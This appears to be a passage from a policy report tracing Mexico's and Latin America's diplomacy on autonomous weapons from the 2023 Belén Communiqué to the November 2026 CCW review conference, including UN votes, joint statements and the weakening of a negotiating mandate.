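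Negotiations could also start inside the CCW without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Article 8 of the convention, under which any party can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties agrees (at least 65 of 128), the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states, including those outside the CCW. The campaign reports that 66 parties already support the experts' draft text as a basis for negotiations, though that does not commit them to this procedure. A state might still be able to veto the final protocol, because Article 8 requires a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Stop Killer Robots considers starting negotiations more important than the choice of forum.

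### What evidence could change minds

Governments disagree over whether the general rules of existing law give clear enough answers when a machine selects the target. Published weapons reviews would help settle this. If several states reviewed similar systems and reached the same conclusions, the American and British position would look much stronger. Contradictory conclusions would support Mexico's position, as would a prosecution that failed because the commander could not have foreseen what the weapon would attack.

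The claim about precision needs figures on civilian deaths from autonomous and human-directed strikes in comparable conditions, including crowded places. Good figures could persuade governments that mainly worry about errors, but they would not address Mexico's moral objection.

Supporters of voluntary standards would have a stronger case if they could show that a state had delayed, changed or cancelled a weapon because it had endorsed such standards. It would also help if the United States and China endorsed the next REAIM text.

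The choice of forum depends on whether the United States and Russia would ever accept binding rules in the CCW, and whether a treaty negotiated elsewhere would restrain them even if they did not join it. The best reason to stay in the CCW would be a public statement from the two countries of the terms on which they would accept binding rules. If their customers and allies joined an outside treaty and then refused to buy, host or operate the weapons it banned, that would be an early sign that the treaty could restrain them.

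## What Mexico and the region did after 2023

The delegates at Belén agreed, in rather soft language, to work together for a treaty, build common positions and keep discussing autonomous weapons within the region. Their governments did much of this over the next nearly four years, though never again with the near-unanimity of February 2023. Mexico endorsed most of the main initiatives.

### The regional texts of 2023

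The first follow-up came a month later, when the Ibero-American summit in Santo Domingo issued a special communiqué on autonomous weapons. The summit, whose member states include Mexico, took the subject from diplomats to heads of government. It also brought the subject to Spain and Portugal, which later backed negotiations in Geneva.

*Regulating autonomous weapons* (Orr, 2023), a speech to Caribbean governments by the Red Cross's director for the Americas, listed three more texts issued by September: a resolution of the Organization of American States (OAS), a communiqué of the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament. Of these three bodies, Mexico is a full member only of the OAS. The United States is also an OAS member, and in March it had said that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. The OAS resolution brought the subject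 to a wider audience, but it is poor evidence that every member wanted a treaty.

Orr praised all these efforts for their "commitment and leadership", though this does not imply that she found a demand for a treaty in each of them. At a Caribbean Community (CARICOM) conference in Port of Spain, she urged the governments there to declare that they would "negotiate and adopt" a binding instrument. That would have gone further than Belén, where the delegates called only for negotiation. The conference led to a CARICOM declaration, which allowed several states outside the CCW to express a collective position. Mexico is not a CARICOM member, so the declaration does not commit it to anything.

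None of these texts is legally binding. They strengthened the Belén call mainly by spreading it to more organisations. Only the Ibero-American and OAS texts came from bodies of which Mexico is a full member.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, in December 2023. Stop Killer Robots (2023) described it as building on the 70-state statement of October 2022, which predates the Belén Communiqué. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and Mexico's 2024 submission in reply is the fullest statement of its case.

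Further resolutions followed each year. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes in December. The table gives the final votes for the first three years and the committee vote for 2026.

| Year | What the resolution or draft asked for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | A report on governments' views | 152 | 4 | 11 |
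| 2024 (79/62) | Informal consultations in New York, open to all states | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 (80/57) | Completion of the Geneva text, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| 2026 (draft L.37) | An advance to negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Mexico was one of the 16 original sponsors of the 2024 draft, alongside Brazil, Costa Rica, Guatemala, and Trinidad and Tobago, according to the United Nations record. Five more states from the region added their names later. In 2025 Mexico, Brazil and Costa Rica were again among the sponsors of the draft, L.41, which had 21 in all.

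The sponsors of the 2024 resolution had to settle for a text without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributed this to strong resistance from a few governments, above all the United States. The United States still did not vote against the resolution. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the opponents, along with 15 abstainers, of which Nicaragua was the only one from Latin America.

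By October 2026 the United States was voting no, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The 163 votes in favour were slightly more than in earlier committee votes, which had 161 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and 156 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The sponsors kept nearly all their supporters as they came closer to asking for negotiations, but they lost the United States, whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover.

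Mexico also made concessions in L.41. The text only notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument, and the sponsors' own request refers to "an instrument", which could be voluntary. The sponsors accepted that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances", although Mexico criticised a similar argument in the same committee that month. They had also listed international criminal law among the bodies of law that apply to these weapons. United Nations records show that the resolution adopted by the Assembly omits that reference, even though Mexico was particularly concerned with prosecuting commanders.

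### Vienna and New York

Governments also met outside the Assembly's formal sessions, at a conference Austria hosted in Vienna in April 2024. It ended with a summary by the Austrian chair. Participants did not have to agree on the summary's wording line by line, so it is weaker evidence of Mexico's commitment than the drafts Mexico sponsored.

The consultations the Assembly had ordered took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Mexico as a speaker in five of the thematic sessions, on the Secretary-General's report and on legal, security, technological and ethical questions. Few governments spoke more often. But Mexico is not listed for the session on regional conferences, where Costa Rica and Chile both spoke, although that session was the obvious place to promote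 the Belén Communiqué.

### The 42 states, and who was missing

In September 2025, Brazil told the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, on behalf of 42 states including Mexico, that the chair's rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that the states were "ready to move ahead". Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the convention and three observers.

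Counts of this group differ because its membership changed. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November, when Brazil and four European states submitted the statement as a working paper. The United Nations (2025) paper lists 44 states because it leaves out Malawi and Samoa, which had backed the September version. The figure of 46 includes every state that joined either version.

Twelve Latin American and Caribbean states supported both: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. Of the 29 states that the New Zealand campaigners had listed at Belén, 17 supported neither:

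- Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Guyana, Haiti, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago;
- Argentina, Bolivia, Cuba, Honduras, Paraguay and Venezuela.

The four states missing from the attendance list (Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis) did not join either.

Not all of these absences indicate a change of mind. Some Caribbean states are outside the CCW and may not have had a delegate present, though Kiribati and Thailand supported the statement as observers. A few weeks later, Cuba and Venezuela sponsored L.41, a draft that looked forward to negotiations on the same text. Argentina's absence is the most striking because in 2022 it had headed the list of 23 states that wanted new rules. Its change of government in December 2023 may explain the absence. Still, well under half of the Belén participants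 took a common position on the first concrete proposal to start negotiations, although their delegates had undertaken to advance such positions.

Mexico also gave up some wording to join a group that included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. At Belén, the delegates had called it paramount to maintain "meaningful human control". The group's joint statement instead welcomed growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines language that Britain and the United States prefer. It also left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

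Mexico returned to its own position on that last point within weeks. On 23 October 2025 it told the First Committee that the Dutch chair's document had sufficient elements and was a solid basis for an instrument, but that the outcome "must be a legally binding instrument" (Mexico's translation). Mexico had accepted an open-ended joint text to win more partners, but it kept asking for a treaty when it spoke alone.

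The CCW itself was functioning poorly by then. Its parties had trouble finding a country to chair their annual meeting in November 2025 and cut a three-day agenda to half an hour of administrative decisions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

Support for negotiations kept growing anyway. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, added 26 states to its count of supporters after the March 2026 session, many of them through a statement by the African Group. An updated statement, which Brazil read in September for 47 countries, added four more. That made 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, which is a majority of its 128 members. The count covered governments willing to negotiate on a particular text, some of which had never said that they wanted the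 result to be binding.

### The proposal for a treaty in one year

The experts finished their work in early September 2026 and agreed on a set of elements by consensus, after the United States and Russia had deleted or weakened several widely supported provisions. The experts' mandate was about to expire, and all the parties would decide what came next in November at the review conference, which is held every few years.

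Mexico was among the countries that pushed for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. On 23 September it co-sponsored a high-level forum in New York with Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, the Philippines and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Eduardo Sanchez, a director general in Mexico's foreign ministry, as saying, "We cannot delegate matters of life and death to an algorithm."

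Three weeks later Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol to the CCW. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) gives the terms. An expert group open to all parties would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027, and would have to send a draft protocol to the parties' annual meeting that year. The seven countries asked the negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September and did not list any weapons to ban.

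Accounts differ on how many states supported this plan. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists the same seven countries. But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says that "a dozen states" had supported the one-year deadline, and links this support to the conference's working paper WP.7. Both figures could be right if about five more states joined after October, as often happens with UN papers. Neither account names these other states. The sponsor list on WP.7 would resolve the difference, but Mexico was among the first seven either way.

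A slower plan soon superseded theirs. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate. Like theirs, it provided for negotiations on a protocol, but it allowed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, which would have given negotiators five more days in total and an extra year. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline and said that states should reject any mandate for less than a protocol.

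### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Most delegations wanted a treaty. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and La Voz de Michoacán's *Casi cien países apoyan tratado internacional para limitar armas autónomas* (2026) included Mexico among them.

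The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours new law, and the meetings were closed, so his judgments deserve some caution. The Associated Press confirms the outcome. According to Løvold, the 2028 proposal changed like this:

1. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. Some proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Another sentence suggested that the outcome would mainly clarify or codify existing law.
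2. On Friday afternoon a new draft provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. The CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached.
3. During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same thing without the presumption.
4. At about two in the morning on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The question of legal force had been left for later.
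5. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced the first, and the second had disappeared.

The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with work continuing until 2028. Governments that negotiate an instrument bargain over a text they intend to accept, whereas a group can elaborate one for two years without settling whether any government will accept it. The parties could still turn the result into a binding protocol, but any one of them could veto that decision too.

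This was a heavy defeat for the aims of the Belén Communiqué. In about a day and a half, the parties removed the negotiations, binding force and prohibitions that the delegates in Belén had called for. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short.

The consensus rule gives Mexico the same veto as Russia, so the decision passed only because Mexico and the other supporters of a treaty allowed it. They had a respectable reason, since the experts' mandate was ending and a refusal could have left the CCW with no work on autonomous weapons. But they had also said publicly for months that anything less than negotiations would be inadequate. Neither Løvold nor the Associated Press quotes a Mexican delegate on this choice. The Latin American quoted in the press was Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who said that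 technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference, the General Assembly's committee voted to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations, which the CCW has since declined to do. If the full Assembly voted for the same text, it would repeat the request but give it no more force in Geneva. The Assembly would need a different resolution to open negotiations itself.

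### Mexico, Costa Rica and Brazil

Costa Rica did the most to make autonomous weapons a regional subject. It hosted the Belén conference and invited campaigners to address the OAS Permanent Council, where they argued for a ban on systems that target people (Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States*). It also sponsored the Assembly drafts of 2024 and 2025 and joined the 42 states. It has been less prominent in Geneva. It was not among the 26 countries that spoke most in the experts' session of March 2026, according to Automated Decision Research, or among the seven states behind the October proposal.

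Brazil became the region's main spokesman in Geneva. It read out the joint statements of 2025 and 2026 and spoke at least ten times in that March session. Only four other countries spoke that often. Mexico spoke at least five times. It is harder to find an initiative that Mexico led by itself, but it sponsored or signed nearly all of the initiatives: both Assembly drafts, the joint statement, the New York forum and the one-year proposal. Of the three countries, only Brazil also sponsored or signed all five.

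Mexico would probably have voted and signed in much the same way if Costa Rica had never held the Belén conference. Five of the seven states behind the October 2026 proposal (Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) had already worked together as a group in Geneva in 2021. That year Mexico also proposed, with Brazil and Chile, elements for a framework leading to a binding instrument. Its later actions follow easily from those positions and partnerships. The sponsors of L.41 and the 42 states cited the Secretary-General and the Red Cross in their texts but did not mention Belén.

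The communiqué is more likely to have influenced the region around Mexico. In 2021 Latin American supporters of new rules were split between two groups in Geneva. Human Rights Watch described a group of ten states, including Costa Rica, Panama and Peru, that wanted a protocol banning all anti-personnel autonomous weapons, while Brazil, Chile and Mexico generally spoke separately. Costa Rica's group still had its own plan the next year, set out in the United Nations' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which neither Mexico nor Brazil sponsored. By 2026 Panama was proposing a treaty mandate together with Mexico and Brazil. Belén may have helped bring the two groups together, although Mexico, Costa Rica and Panama had already signed the 23-state paper in 2022.

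The evidence from the Caribbean is stronger. Trinidad and Tobago took part in the Belén conference, hosted the CARICOM meeting seven months later and co-sponsored the 2024 Assembly draft. It had not signed the 23-state paper or the roadmap, so its activity after Belén looks more like something new.
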